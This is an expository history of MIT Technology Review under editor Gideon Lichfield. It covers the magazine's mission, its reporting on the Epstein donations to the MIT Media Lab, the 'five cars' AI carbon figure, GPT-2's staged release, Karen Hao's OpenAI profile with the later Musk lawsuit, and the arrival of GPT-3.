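# MIT Technology Review under Gideon Lichfield, 2017 to 2021

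## A new editor and a new mission, 2017 to 2018

MIT Technology Review is an American magazine about new technologies and their effects on business and society. It began in 1899 as a periodical for graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which still owns it. Gideon Lichfield, a British journalist, edited it from December 2017 until March 2021, when he left for Wired. During his term, its reporters covered the early large language models, the kind of program behind later chatbots, and the companies building them. Lichfield also gave the magazine an explicit mission to improve the decisions people make about technology, which is a fair standard for judging its AI coverage.

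In a September 2019 statement, MIT Technology Review described itself as a non-profit media company, wholly owned by MIT but editorially independent. Senior MIT officers hold most of the seats on its board, including the chair. The board oversees the finances and advises the chief executive and senior staff on strategy. MIT also supplements the magazine's own revenue with money from its general budget.

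For most of the magazine's first century, its readers were mainly alumni. In the late 1990s John Benditt, an editor who came from the journal Science, turned it into a newsstand title. Circulation rose from about 90,000 to 320,000, according to McMurray in *Amplifying the Institution's Mission*, a profile of the magazine's creative director, Eric Mongeon. Alumni continued to receive the magazine, and in 2003 about 95,000 of them got free copies, alongside 220,000 paying subscribers. The alumni edition carries an extra section of MIT news.

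### What Lichfield inherited

Jason Pontin, who became editor in 2004 and publisher a year later, moved the magazine toward the web. In 2012, Adweek reported, he added "MIT" to the name, opened a rebuilt website that was free to everyone, and reduced the role of print. The site was then approaching 4.5 million monthly readers, about twice as many as a year earlier.

A later account is hard to reconcile with this. *Lessons from MIT Technology Review's digital transformation*, a write-up by FIPP, the magazine publishers' association, of a talk with chief executive Elizabeth Bramson-Boudreau, says that in 2015 the magazine "only appeared in print". It had no social media channels, and its journalists did not use a content management system, the software newsrooms use to publish online. Bramson-Boudreau joined from The Economist that year and became chief executive and publisher in the summer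 of 2017, according to Folio's *MIT Technology Review Redesigns for the Greater Good* (2018).

Adweek's version is the better evidence because it dates from the time and includes traffic figures, whereas FIPP was describing an executive's turnaround some eight years after it began. Mongeon's memories, as McMurray reports them, suggest how the print-only story might have arisen. Under the digital-first plan, staff uploaded articles daily, but without a printer's deadline, editors kept wanting another hour or another day. Things became disorganised and the print edition suffered. Lichfield probably took over a large website and a newsroom that had never quite worked out how to run it alongside a magazine.

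Lichfield also took over a business plan that already included AI. Bramson-Boudreau told FIPP that a conference on AI was one of the magazine's most successful products. Under the plan, newsletters on AI, space and the future of work would attract interested readers, some of whom would buy conference tickets. She expected advertising to keep shrinking, so the long-term aim was to rely on subscriptions for revenue.

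After Pontin left, David Rotman held the editor's title for some months. In November 2017 MIT Technology Review announced that Lichfield would take over. He had studied physics and the philosophy of science, then spent 16 years at The Economist, first as a science writer and later as a correspondent in Mexico City, Moscow and Jerusalem. In 2012 he left to help found Quartz, a business news site designed for phones, where he hired the first journalists and set much of the tone. He was also a fellow in 2014–15 at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, where he worked on using speculative fiction to explain complicated technical and social issues to the public.

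This background helps explain Lichfield's interest in who makes the choices about technology, though it did not make him an AI specialist. In the announcement, he spoke of the magazine's potential to shape conversations about how people develop and use technology, an idea close to the mission he published seven months later.

### The argument of the editor's letter

On June 27, 2018, MIT Technology Review (2018) published Lichfield's case for the mission in an editor's letter titled *MIT Technology Review's new design—and new mission*. He begins by recalling that the magazine relaunched in 1998, near the peak of the dot-com boom, as "MIT's Magazine of Innovation", while its rivals were selling technology as a way to become richer, sexier and better connected. Twenty years later, he writes, that confidence has faltered because of trolling, fake news, echo chambers, election hacking, cybercrime,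 privacy breaches, immensely powerful companies and the automation of jobs.

Lichfield then cites the 1985 dictum of Melvin Kranzberg, a historian at Georgia Tech, that "technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He takes this to mean that a technology can have both good and bad effects, depending on how and where people use it. He thinks people who build things without planning for the consequences keep forgetting this, as do people who want to halt new technologies outright.

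He then argues, as a corollary, that if technology's effects depend on how it is used, society does not have to choose between fighting it and submitting to it. In his view, technology comes out of human decisions, which people can make well or badly. He grants that nobody can stop progress, "but you can direct its course."

Lichfield divides the people who make decisions about technology into makers, users and framers. Makers build the technology, users live with it, and framers write the laws, regulations and financial rules around it. He thinks all three groups are choosing badly. Makers are too focused on financial success. Users cannot see how their lives are changing, because the change is gradual. Framers rarely understand the inventions they make rules for. He concludes that technology journalists should no longer only explain technology and its ramifications, but should also help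 all these people make better decisions. He promises more reporting on ethics and policy as one way to do this.

The argument has weaknesses. It somewhat undercuts Kranzberg's last clause, since most people would call a technology more or less neutral if its effects depended entirely on how and where people used it. More seriously, Lichfield's remedy does not fit his diagnosis of the makers. Users and framers, as he describes them, lack knowledge, and journalism can supply some. But makers chasing money may already know what they are doing, and better articles will change their incentives only by embarrassing them or informing their regulators and customers. A magazine that took the mission seriously would therefore have to investigate companies as well as explain inventions.

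The mission looks like the joint work of Lichfield and Bramson-Boudreau, though how much of it was his own is unclear. He wrote the letter, and in his staff biography, MIT Technology Review's *Gideon Lichfield*, he says he wants the magazine to lead on emerging technology, its impacts and "the human choices that lie behind it". But in a press release that MIT Technology Review issued the same day as the letter, Bramson-Boudreau said she wanted technology to make life better for everyone, "not just the lucky few", and Lichfield's letter ends with nearly the same phrase. She also told Folio that she was trying to rally people behind a vision of the magazine as the most "authoritative, influential, and trusted" in its field, which are almost exactly the adjectives in the mission statement.

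### From better decisions to a force for good

The 2018 statement committed the magazine to bringing about "better informed and more conscious decisions about technology". On a staff page from about 2020, MIT Technology Review instead gave its mission as "to make technology a greater force for good", with better-informed decisions as the means. The Org's *Gideon Lichfield*, an unsigned career profile and therefore a weak source, credits Lichfield with the later version.

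Lichfield had already written in the 2018 letter that technology journalism should strive to make technology "more of a force for good", but there the idea was a supporting argument. Making it the official purpose changed what counted as success. Suppose a company weighs all the evidence and then knowingly releases something harmful. It has made an informed and conscious decision, so the magazine has done its job by the 2018 wording but failed by the later one. An editor can judge whether a decision was well informed without saying much about what is good, but judging whether technology is "a greater force for good" requires some view of the good, which the mission statement does not contain.

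### One subject per issue

The mission came with a redesign by the firm Pentagram and a new purpose for the print magazine. Lichfield wrote in his letter that print editions had become "best of" collections of stories already online. He reasoned that print and the website should do different jobs because people use print and screens differently. The website would continue to cover a wide range of technologies, in everything from short news items to long reports. Each print issue would be more like a book, examining a single theme from many angles. The July/August 2018 issue was about the economy and what AI, big data and powerful technology firms meant for work and prosperity. The autumn issue was about how to save democracy from technology, and Lichfield presented it and the mission at the Brown Institute's event *Rethinking Tech, Ethics, and Democracy with MIT Tech Review's Gideon Lichfield*.

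There was also a commercial reason. *MIT Tech Review doubles down on print edition* (Roush, 2018) reports that Bramson-Boudreau told Nieman Lab, a site that covers the news business, that a magazine published six times a year serves readers poorly if it reprints what they could have read online a month earlier. Print with online access cost $29.95 a year. The fullest package, with event discounts and no advertisements, cost $79.95, and she felt that readers needed a more compelling reason to pay for it.

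Several readers had already told Lichfield that they disliked the themed issues, regardless of what happened online. His letter doesn't give their reasons, but one was probably that a subscriber with no interest in the theme would have nothing to read in print for two months. His only answer was that he was convinced the change would give the magazine a bigger part in the public conversation. When McMurray profiled Mongeon, the magazine was still printing six single-topic issues a year and publishing as many as 40 stories a week online.

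### Impartiality and the owner

Readers may suspect a magazine that sets out to improve decisions of shading its reporting to serve that aim. Lichfield came closest to addressing this concern before he became editor, in Jackson School Journal's *Interview with Gideon Lichfield* (2015). He said that personal integrity comes from honesty, from "being clear about your opinions and where they come from", and from admitting mistakes. He preferred the good blogger, who shows where an idea came from and accepts correction, to the old American news anchor with an air of infallibility. He was talking about individual writers, but a publication can apply the same standard by declaring its aim, showing its evidence and correcting its errors.

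That works for most of what a technology magazine prints. A reporter can want people to decide well about facial recognition without favouring either a ban or a sale. Choosing which stories to run is the harder problem, because readers can check a published argument but not the stories an editor passed over. A newsroom convinced that technology has gone wrong will find plenty of examples, and may report all of them accurately.

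A separate, more concrete concern is the magazine's independence from MIT. Mongeon told McMurray that the brand is "really an amplifier for the institute", but people in an independent newsroom don't usually describe their work for its owner that way.

The magazine faced a test in September 2019. Joichi Ito, a member of its board since March 2015, had admitted in August to taking money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein, both for his own ventures and for the MIT Media Lab, the well-known research laboratory he directed. Epstein had been convicted in 2008 of procuring an underage girl for prostitution, and had just died in jail while facing sex trafficking charges.

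On September 4 the lab held a meeting of all its members, and a journalist from the magazine attended. In *MIT Media Lab founder: Taking Jeffrey Epstein's money was justified*, published the same day, Angela Chen and Karen Hao (2019) reported that Ito told the meeting the lab had received $525,000 from Epstein. Near the end Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, stood up unprompted and said he had advised Ito to take the money and would still say "Take it." One woman began to cry, and a research scientist, Kate Darling, shouted at him to shut up. WBUR (2019), a Boston public radio station, and CJR's *The broader lessons of the MIT Media Lab's Epstein scandal* (2019) credited the magazine for its account of the meeting.

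Chen and Hao disclosed Ito's board seat in the article. They first reported that Negroponte would have backed Epstein's donations even if he had known of the suspected trafficking. Negroponte then told the Boston Globe, and confirmed to the magazine, that he was defending only the original decision, based on what people knew at the time. Given the later charges, he wrote, "nobody would or should have taken his money". The magazine changed the headline and text and added a note in which the editors attributed the change to ambiguity in his remarks rather than to their own mistake. That explanation is a little generous to the editors, though people in the room did disagree about what he had meant.

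The episode is good evidence of the magazine's independence. Within hours, the reporters embarrassed their owner and a sitting member of their own board. They also named the MIT provost, Marty Schmidt, who chaired the magazine's board by about 2020, as the official who would convene the inquiry into the donations. Still, a whole laboratory had heard Negroponte, so withholding the story would have achieved little. The worst facts came from The New Yorker, where Ronan Farrow reported on September 6 that Ito had pursued Epstein's money harder than anyone had admitted and had worked to conceal its source in internal records. Ito resigned the next day and left the magazine's board.

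The magazine did not publish its full statement about its ties to the lab until September 10, after outside enquiries. It had held many of its conferences in the lab's building, and in exchange let some of the lab's corporate members in free or at a discount. It had also planned a series of blockchain events with lab staff. The credit for the reporting belongs to Chen and Hao, and Lichfield's part in it is not on record.

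### Terms in the AI coverage

The AI stories of the next two and a half years use a few technical terms. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Given the start of a sentence, it assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model slightly to make that word more probable. To generate text, the program picks a probable word, adds it to the sentence and repeats the process.

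A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Reporters often use the parameter count to measure a model's size, but it is only a rough guide to ability because the amount and quality of the training text also matter.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans. People disagree about exactly what would qualify, so two companies that both say they are pursuing AGI may mean different things.

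Arguments about the dangers of AI tend to divide over timing. Present harms are damage from AI already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and misinformation. A reporter can find the people affected and check their stories. Loss-of-control risk is the danger that very capable future AI acts against human interests and cannot be stopped. Reporters covering it have to rely on experiments, theory and the judgement of researchers who disagree with one another. Nearly all the troubles Lichfield listed in June 2018 were present harms. His letter does not mention loss of control, although losing control of AI would end people's ability to direct technology's course, which he was counting on.

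## The AI desk, its newsletter and GPT-2, 2018 to 2019

Will Knight was the senior figure on the AI desk when Lichfield arrived. He had come from the British weekly New Scientist in 2008 and, according to Talking Biz News, covered machine learning, automated driving and robotics as MIT Technology Review's senior editor for AI.

Karen Hao joined in 2018 from Quartz, where she had been a reporter and data scientist. Before that, she was an engineer at the first startup to spin out of Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. Her staff biography, MIT Technology Review's *Karen Hao*, gives her beat as the ethics and social impact of AI and its uses for social good. Lichfield had also come from Quartz, though that doesn't show that he recruited her. Hao was soon writing most of the AI coverage. Of ten consecutive AI stories that MIT Technology Review listed between December 21, 2018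 and February 4, 2019, she wrote eight alone and one with Knight.

Knight left for Wired in 2019. Will Douglas Heaven was senior editor for AI by early 2020. Heaven has a doctorate in computer science from Imperial College London, and had been chief technology editor at New Scientist and founding editor of Future Now, a BBC site on technology and geopolitics, according to MIT Technology Review's *Will Douglas Heaven*.

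### The Algorithm

The Algorithm, the magazine's weekly email newsletter on AI, probably predates Hao. A newsletter directory listing, InboxReads' *The Algorithm* (2018), shows that it was added on January 11, less than two weeks into the year she joined. The most likely founder is Jackie Snow, a former associate editor for AI, but that is a guess from her job title. Her biography, MIT Technology Review's *Jackie Snow*, says she covers "what's wrong with the hype" and that the word "Terminator" appears nowhere near her stories.

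Whoever started the newsletter, Hao used it to go through the field's latest news and research. The Webby Awards' *The Algorithm* (2019) lists it as a nominee among email newsletters and credits Hao as the reporter. The Webbys are annual prizes for work on the internet, and the newsletter did not win one. Some biographies of Hao overstate the nomination. Goethe-Institut's *Karen Hao* states that the Webbys named it one of the best newsletters on the internet, and wrongly gives the year as 2018. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Karen Hao* correctly lists it as nominated in 2019.

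By December 18, 2020, The Algorithm was available only to paying subscribers. MIT Technology Review's *Newsletters* page that day offered it on Fridays, with the slogan "Artificial intelligence, demystified" and the label "Subscriber Exclusive". The cheapest subscription was $50 a year. The restriction made commercial sense, since Bramson-Boudreau planned to support the magazine through subscriptions. It was less consistent with a mission to improve decisions about technology, because the people who most need AI explained are presumably not the ones already paying for a technology magazine.

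### Which dangers came first

On January 7, 2019, Knight and Hao published "Never mind killer robots", a list of six "real AI dangers" to watch for that year: crashes by self-driving cars, political manipulation online, military uses of AI, surveillance by face recognition, faked images and video, and discrimination by algorithms. They paired each with a controversy from 2018. All six are present harms, and the list mentions loss-of-control risk only as something to stop worrying about.

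Hao's stories over the next few weeks followed the list. She wrote about courts using risk scores trained on biased historical data, and about how bias enters at several stages of building a system. Three days after the list, she also covered a more distant concern, reporting on a survey that found Americans thought human-level AI was likely to do more harm than good.

The Economist's *There are no killer robots yet*, written for the same new year, also opened with the Terminator and moved on to more ordinary concerns. For comparison with the press as a whole, Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević, in *AI in the headlines* (2020), searched a large news database in October 2018 for English-language articles since 2013 that mentioned AI and ethics close together. They found 903 results. After they removed duplicates, transcripts, pieces about fiction and off-topic articles, 254 remained, including 129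 from 2018.

They then coded each article for its tone, the issues it raised, its recommendations and the technology it covered. Prejudice was the most common issue, in 57 articles, followed by privacy (55), transparency (45) and job losses or other economic effects (39). Weapons appeared in 29. The tone was balanced or neutral in 173 articles, critical in 55 and enthusiastic in 26. Only 28 articles mentioned any ethical theory or set of principles, and seven of those cited the novelist Isaac Asimov's "three laws of robotics". Coin pointed out in NC State's *Talking About How We Talk About the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that these laws are not a formal ethical framework.

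Knight and Hao's list therefore looks much like the rest of the press's coverage, except that it left out jobs, a subject to which the magazine had just given a whole issue. The similarity is partly a result of the sampling, since the sample contains only articles that used words like "ethics", and such articles are often about bias. A second study, *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*, used software to sort critical press articles and found two separate conversations. The desk had picked the one about bias, surveillance and censorship by everyday algorithms, while the other was about robots and autonomous AI.

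It had a decent reason to focus on present harms, since they are easier to check. But the headline's "never mind" encouraged readers to treat the fact that AI was already hurting people as evidence about what more capable AI would do later, which it isn't.

Ouchchy and colleagues found that press articles raised problems without saying what to do about them, a weakness that bears more directly on Lichfield's mission. They counted 57 articles that raised prejudice but only three recommendations for dealing with bias. They called the coverage realistic but still shallow.

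### Five cars

In June 2019, the desk published its most repeated number in an article by Hao (2019), under a headline that equated the carbon from training one AI model with the lifetime emissions of five cars. The figure came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), a study from the University of Massachusetts Amherst.

They ran several language-processing models for up to a day each and measured the power the chips drew. They multiplied this by the full training time that each model's developers had reported, then by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads in an average data centre, and finally by 0.954, the pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of average American electricity. Take the larger version of the Transformer, the 2017 design on which later language models rest. Eight chips and their supporting hardware drew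 about 1,515 watts for 84 hours:

1.515 kW × 84 h × 1.58 × 0.954 ≈ 192 pounds

The average car, including its fuel, accounts for 126,000 pounds of emissions, about 650 times as much as training this model once.

The five-car figure came from neural architecture search, in which a computer, rather than a person, chooses a model's design by training thousands of candidates for a while and keeping the best. Google researchers had used it to find an improved Transformer. Strubell and her co-authors estimated that the search took 274,120 hours on the same eight chips. Replacing 84 hours with that number in the formula gives 626,155 pounds, or 4.97 cars.

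| What the figure covers | Pounds of CO2 equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger Transformer once | 192 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Training BERT, a Google language model, once | 1,438 | Strubell and colleagues |
| Six months of developing one research model | 78,468 | Strubell and colleagues |
| An average car's lifetime, with fuel | 126,000 | Strubell and colleagues |
| The architecture search, as estimated in 2019 | 626,155 | Strubell and colleagues |

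Hao's article was more accurate than its headline. The text named neural architecture search, reported that it was very costly for little gain, and put emissions at roughly 1,400 pounds for BERT, the most costly model without it. A careful reader could work out that the headline was wrong for ordinary training by a factor of more than 400. But the second paragraph presented 626,000 pounds as the amount that training "several common large AI models" can emit. MIT Technology Review (2019) also called the study a life cycle assessment, although the study counted only electricity and not the manufacture of the computers.

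The researchers share the blame. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which has Strubell among its four authors, reports that their summary table put the search under the heading "Training one model", and that an author's tweet showing the comparison spread widely before the press picked it up. The six-month project would have made the better headline. Its estimate came from the team's real training logs, covered 4,789 training jobs, and equalled about three-fifths of a car's lifetime emissions.

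The estimate itself was also wrong. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), by a team that included the people who had run the Google search, put the true emissions at 3.2 metric tons, 88 times less than the estimated 284. Strubell's team had assumed that every candidate was a full-sized model, but Google had used a smaller model and fed it an eighth as much data at each step. Correcting this reduces the figure by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tons. The rest of the difference comes from Google's more efficient chips and data centre. The Google team had an obvious interest in a low number, but it also had the measurements, and it conceded that the original paper on the search had scattered the necessary details across several subsections.

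*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) then addressed the error in the headline. A search happens once for a whole class of problems, and anyone can reuse the design it finds, so counting the whole search in each training run's emissions overstates them. Training a medium-sized version of the model the search found took 120 chip-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms.

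Models later grew so much that the incorrect five-car figure became too low for the largest of them. The 2021 paper put the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, at 552 tons, nearly ten cars. Luccioni and colleagues cite 11,390 tons for Meta's Llama 3 family, about 40 times the five-car figure. This growth also counts against the forecast in the title of Patterson's paper, at least for the largest models. The old figure kept circulating too. Luccioni's team checked 100 news articles from a 2025 search on ChatGPT's energy use and found that 9% repeated it.

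Even so, the June 2019 headline was misleading. A student deciding whether to train an ordinary model would have concluded from it that doing so was an environmental catastrophe, when the emissions were closer to one passenger's share of a long flight, or much less.

### GPT-2 arrives

In late January 2019, Hao published an analysis of 16,625 research papers suggesting that the era of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, might be ending. Three weeks later OpenAI, a research institute in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a deep-learning program that could write text.

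Knight covered GPT-2 the same day, February 14, in MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019). OpenAI had let the magazine test the program, and the article opens with a sample of its writing. Given the start of a sentence in which Russia declares war on the United States after Donald Trump accidentally does something, GPT-2 added a missile fired into the air, a statement from Moscow and an "extremely concerned" White House. Knight told readers only after the sample that no person had written it.

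According to the article, OpenAI had trained the program on 45 million web pages, chosen through the discussion site Reddit, in the hope of making a general tool that could translate and answer questions as well as write. Most language programs of the time needed people to label their training text, but this one learned patterns from unlabeled text. Knight wrote that much of the output was "superficially coherent gibberish" or seemed lifted from online news, but that it was often remarkably realistic.

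Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Knight that the team had quickly found it could easily generate malicious-looking text. If the technology matured, which he thought would take one or two years, "it could be used for disinformation or propaganda". OpenAI would therefore publish only a simplified version. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, admired the research and thought such general systems were the future, but he was less worried about misuse. "You don't need AI to create fake news," he wrote. "People can easily do it :)"

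Socher's reply is true but doesn't quite address Clark's concern that a machine could write disinformation in bulk, perhaps tailored to each reader, and for less money than a troll farm, which has to pay its writers. In February 2019, neither of them could settle whether the expensive part of a disinformation campaign was writing the material or getting people to read and believe it.

### Nine months of staged release

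OpenAI's plan, which became known as staged release, was to publish smaller versions of a model first and the full version later, so that people could watch for misuse. It released the smallest of GPT-2's four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019, followed by the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

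Some AI researchers suspected a publicity stunt, since calling a program too dangerous to publish also advertises how good it is. They could point to the launch, in which OpenAI gave the magazine the tool and a frightening angle for its story, while the public got a cut-down version. Knight quoted someone who doubted the danger, but nobody who thought OpenAI should have released everything at once.

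*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), published in November, reviewed the whole process and explained OpenAI's reasons at length. Larger models generally write more coherently, so the team wanted to learn from the smaller ones before deciding whether to release the next. It also wanted to give other researchers time to build defences and the public time to get used to distrusting what it reads. Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the model under agreements with OpenAI, examining extremist uses, bias, detection and how readily people believed its text.

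OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing misuse, but no direct misuse. Those people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by the mid-May release. Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to media attention after the launch. If they were right, the warning and articles like Knight's that carried it did more than GPT-2 itself to interest would-be propagandists. They also admitted that they could learn nothing from forums about governments or sophisticated criminals.

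Withholding GPT-2 did not stop students in Munich and at Brown University from independently reproducing it. The Munich student decided not to publish the model after talking to other researchers, while the Brown group released a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

On balance, a desire for publicity explains the launch better than it explains the following nine months. In that time OpenAI negotiated legal agreements with universities and reported finding hardly any of the misuse it had warned about, neither of which was likely to attract much attention. OpenAI may well have wanted both caution and headlines. It is impossible to tell whether the staged release prevented any harm, because one would expect little misuse either if it worked or if the danger was never great. Opinion stayed divided. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that the decision "sparked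 debate" but that some still recommended the tactic.

### Clark's forecast

Clark had expected the technology to mature by about February 2021. His forecast of its capability was good, and perhaps cautious, since OpenAI announced the far stronger GPT-3 in mid-2020. But "could be used" is a modest claim, while the article's headline about mass production of fake news was a prediction about what people would actually do.

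Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, who had both worked on OpenAI's November report, described the damage GPT-2 might do in a Brookings article, *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*. They gave GPT-2 the headline and first sentence of an article from ZeroHedge, a site known for playing on its readers' fears, and it reproduced the site's feverish style. They doubted that such text would change many minds, because people mostly read what they already agree with. They worried more that a flood of it would make people stop listening to the news at all.

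By 2025 the use that Clark described was routine. OpenAI regularly announced that it had closed the accounts of covert influence operations, some of them linked to Russia and China, that had used its service to write posts, comments and articles. It also reported that most of these operations had reached few real people. Those reports cover only the operations that OpenAI caught on its own service, so they would miss a propagandist using a downloadable model. Still, they suggest that Clark was right about the writing, which cost almost nothing to produce by machine, and that Socher had a point about the rest, since finding an audience remained hard.

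## The OpenAI profile and GPT-3, 2020

OpenAI gave MIT Technology Review an early look at GPT-2 in February 2019. Karen Hao, a reporter, pitched a profile of the company to Niall Firth, an editor at the magazine, and on August 7 of that year she arrived in San Francisco for three days at OpenAI's office. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI sixteen days earlier. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told Hao that the company had never given anyone so much access.

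Hao described the limits on her access to OpenAI in a May 2026 interview. Staff escorted her everywhere and kept her off certain floors and out of certain meetings. A security guard had her picture in case she turned up without permission. Employees were warned on Slack, the office chat service, not to speak to her outside "sanctioned conversations". Many companies escort visiting reporters, but OpenAI had promised to share its work with the world, and Hao found it bizarre that its researchers were nervous about saying the wrong thing.

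For the profile, published in February 2020, she interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts, and obtained some internal documents.

### What the profile argued

*The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) begins with a yearly staff vote on when AGI will arrive. The guesses varied widely, but half the lab thought it likely within 15 years. Hao's central charge is that there was a gap "between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates behind closed doors". In her account, competition and the need for money had worn away the founding ideals of transparency, openness and collaboration.

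Her evidence of secrecy came largely from OpenAI's staff. Many of her sources insisted on anonymity because they were not authorized to speak or feared retaliation. *OpenAI Under Fire* (2020), a summary in The Batch, a newsletter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts the lab's early openness with its later secrecy. In 2016 OpenAI had given everyone full access to Gym, a set of practice environments for programs that learn by trial and error. More recently it had kept some projects quiet, made employees sign non-disclosure agreements and forbidden them to talk to the press.

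Most of the evidence on funding was already public. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, found that it needed far more money to keep up with rivals such as Google's DeepMind, and set up a for-profit arm in early 2019. The new arm capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Critics thought such a high cap was mainly meant to suggest that those returns were possible. Microsoft then invested, and OpenAI named the company its "preferred partner" for turning research into products.

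OpenAI's 2018 charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Hao reported that employees' pay depended partly on how well they adhered to the charter, and that Brockman recited it "like scripture". The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) repeated that phrase. The charter also says OpenAI will count its mission as fulfilled if its work helps somebody else build safe and beneficial AGI, which is hard to reconcile with Hao's description of a lab that wanted to build AGI first.

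Though critical, she credited OpenAI with a steady output of prominent research, and The Next Web noted that she did not dismiss its humanitarian mission outright. She also clearly explained the company's scientific bet. Some researchers thought the techniques needed for AGI already existed and only had to be scaled up and combined, while others expected to need something entirely new. Most were in between, but OpenAI had stayed almost entirely at the scaling end. Many of its advances had come from applying far more computing power to ideas from other labs.

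### Musk, Altman and the Effective Altruism Forum

Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, responded on Twitter by calling for more openness from the company and regulation of the field. He also wrote that his confidence in research director Dario Amodei "for safety is not high". Inverse's *OpenAI's idealism was no match for capitalism* pointed out that Hao's portrait of Amodei was somewhat positive. Amodei left in December 2020, as OpenAI (2020) announced, and later co-founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

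Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the article "clearly bad" in an email to staff but accepted part of its criticism as fair, according to Hao's later book, *Empire of AI* (2025). OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years. That was an odd response if Altman agreed that the company's conduct did not match its image.

The liveliest argument about the profile took place on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about humans losing control of AI. One thread asked whether OpenAI or anyone in the movement had responded to the profile. It opened by agreeing with Rao Kambhampati, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, who thought the profile had the tone of a hit piece but revealed nothing to justify it. Kambhampati had criticised OpenAI himself, so his view carries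 more weight than that of OpenAI's supporters.

One commenter accused Hao of betraying the company. Another answered that her two main criticisms were reasonable. The name OpenAI will lead people to expect openness, and most wouldn't know that the organisation's charter had changed to allow for less of it. Its announcements also sounded like hype, and the news of Microsoft's investment read as though OpenAI was sure it could build AGI. A third person replied that DeepMind, IBM and the makers of self-driving cars had drawn the same complaint. That is true, but it doesn't help OpenAI much, because OpenAI had asked the public to trust it more than those companies.

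Participants also disagreed about what to do next. One wanted people to say publicly that they would be careful with Hao in future, so that journalists would face consequences for uncharitable work. Others thought this would look like an attack on her. One of them suspected that an editor had made the headline and tone harsher, though nobody offered evidence for this.

Kambhampati's complaint is partly fair. The profile did not reveal a crime or a scandal, and its most concrete facts about money were already public. But Hao was accusing OpenAI of drifting from its stated principles, and many small changes can be evidence of that. Her explanation for the drift was weaker, because her anonymous sources could describe how secretive the lab was in 2019 but were less likely to know what its founders had privately intended in 2015.

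### The book and the trial

*Empire of AI* extended the argument to the whole industry. Hao argued that OpenAI had set off a race that was extractive and bad for humanity, and she described the staff's belief in AGI as close to religious. The book also reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wanted a bunker to protect researchers once they had built AGI, and that he told his team entering it would be "optional" (Fortune, 2025). Hao told Big Think that OpenAI had not responded to the book, apart from an indirect post by Altman shortly before publication.

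Better evidence came from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. It produced a large collection of the founders' emails, and OpenAI published more in its own defence. Hao said she felt vindicated by the trial in spring 2026. She had good reason to feel that way about her main point, that OpenAI's public story differed from its private one, but the documents partly contradict her account of how that difference arose.

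OpenAI planned for secrecy almost from the start. In a 2016 email reported by Fortune (2024), Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become "less open" as it got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI also did not have the $1 billion it announced. Altman and Brockman had meant to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce a larger sum so as not to sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover any shortfall. He eventually gave $38,191,066, according to trial figures in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Other donors gave a little over $90 million. The founders were managing OpenAI's image before it had done any research, whereas Hao had described a company whose ideals eroded under pressure.

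The pressure for money also began earlier than outsiders could see. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes an email from December 2016 in which Musk wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". By September 2017, the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and one proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares. Brockman and Sutskever objected that he could end up with absolute control over AGI. Musk then told them to leave or to continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop paying until they committed themselves. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, argued against openness on the grounds that a lab too poor to compete with Google but still publishing its research might be helping Google for free.

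On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Michigan Public, 2026). A lawyer named Brunson had already told Fortune (2026) that Musk's story fitted nonprofit law poorly. OpenAI's nonprofit still existed, and the law allows nonprofits to earn profits as long as they don't distribute them to shareholders.

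Hao's profile has a small bearing on the verdict in Musk's suit against OpenAI, because it described the for-profit arm and the Microsoft deal, and Musk publicly responded to it in February 2020. He told the court that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, according to The Free Press Journal. The jury decided that he knew of the restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

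### GPT-3 and Heaven's verdict

Three months after the profile, OpenAI published results from GPT-3, the first large test of its strategy of building larger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. In July 2020 the company began letting selected people try it, and the samples they posted spread quickly on social media.

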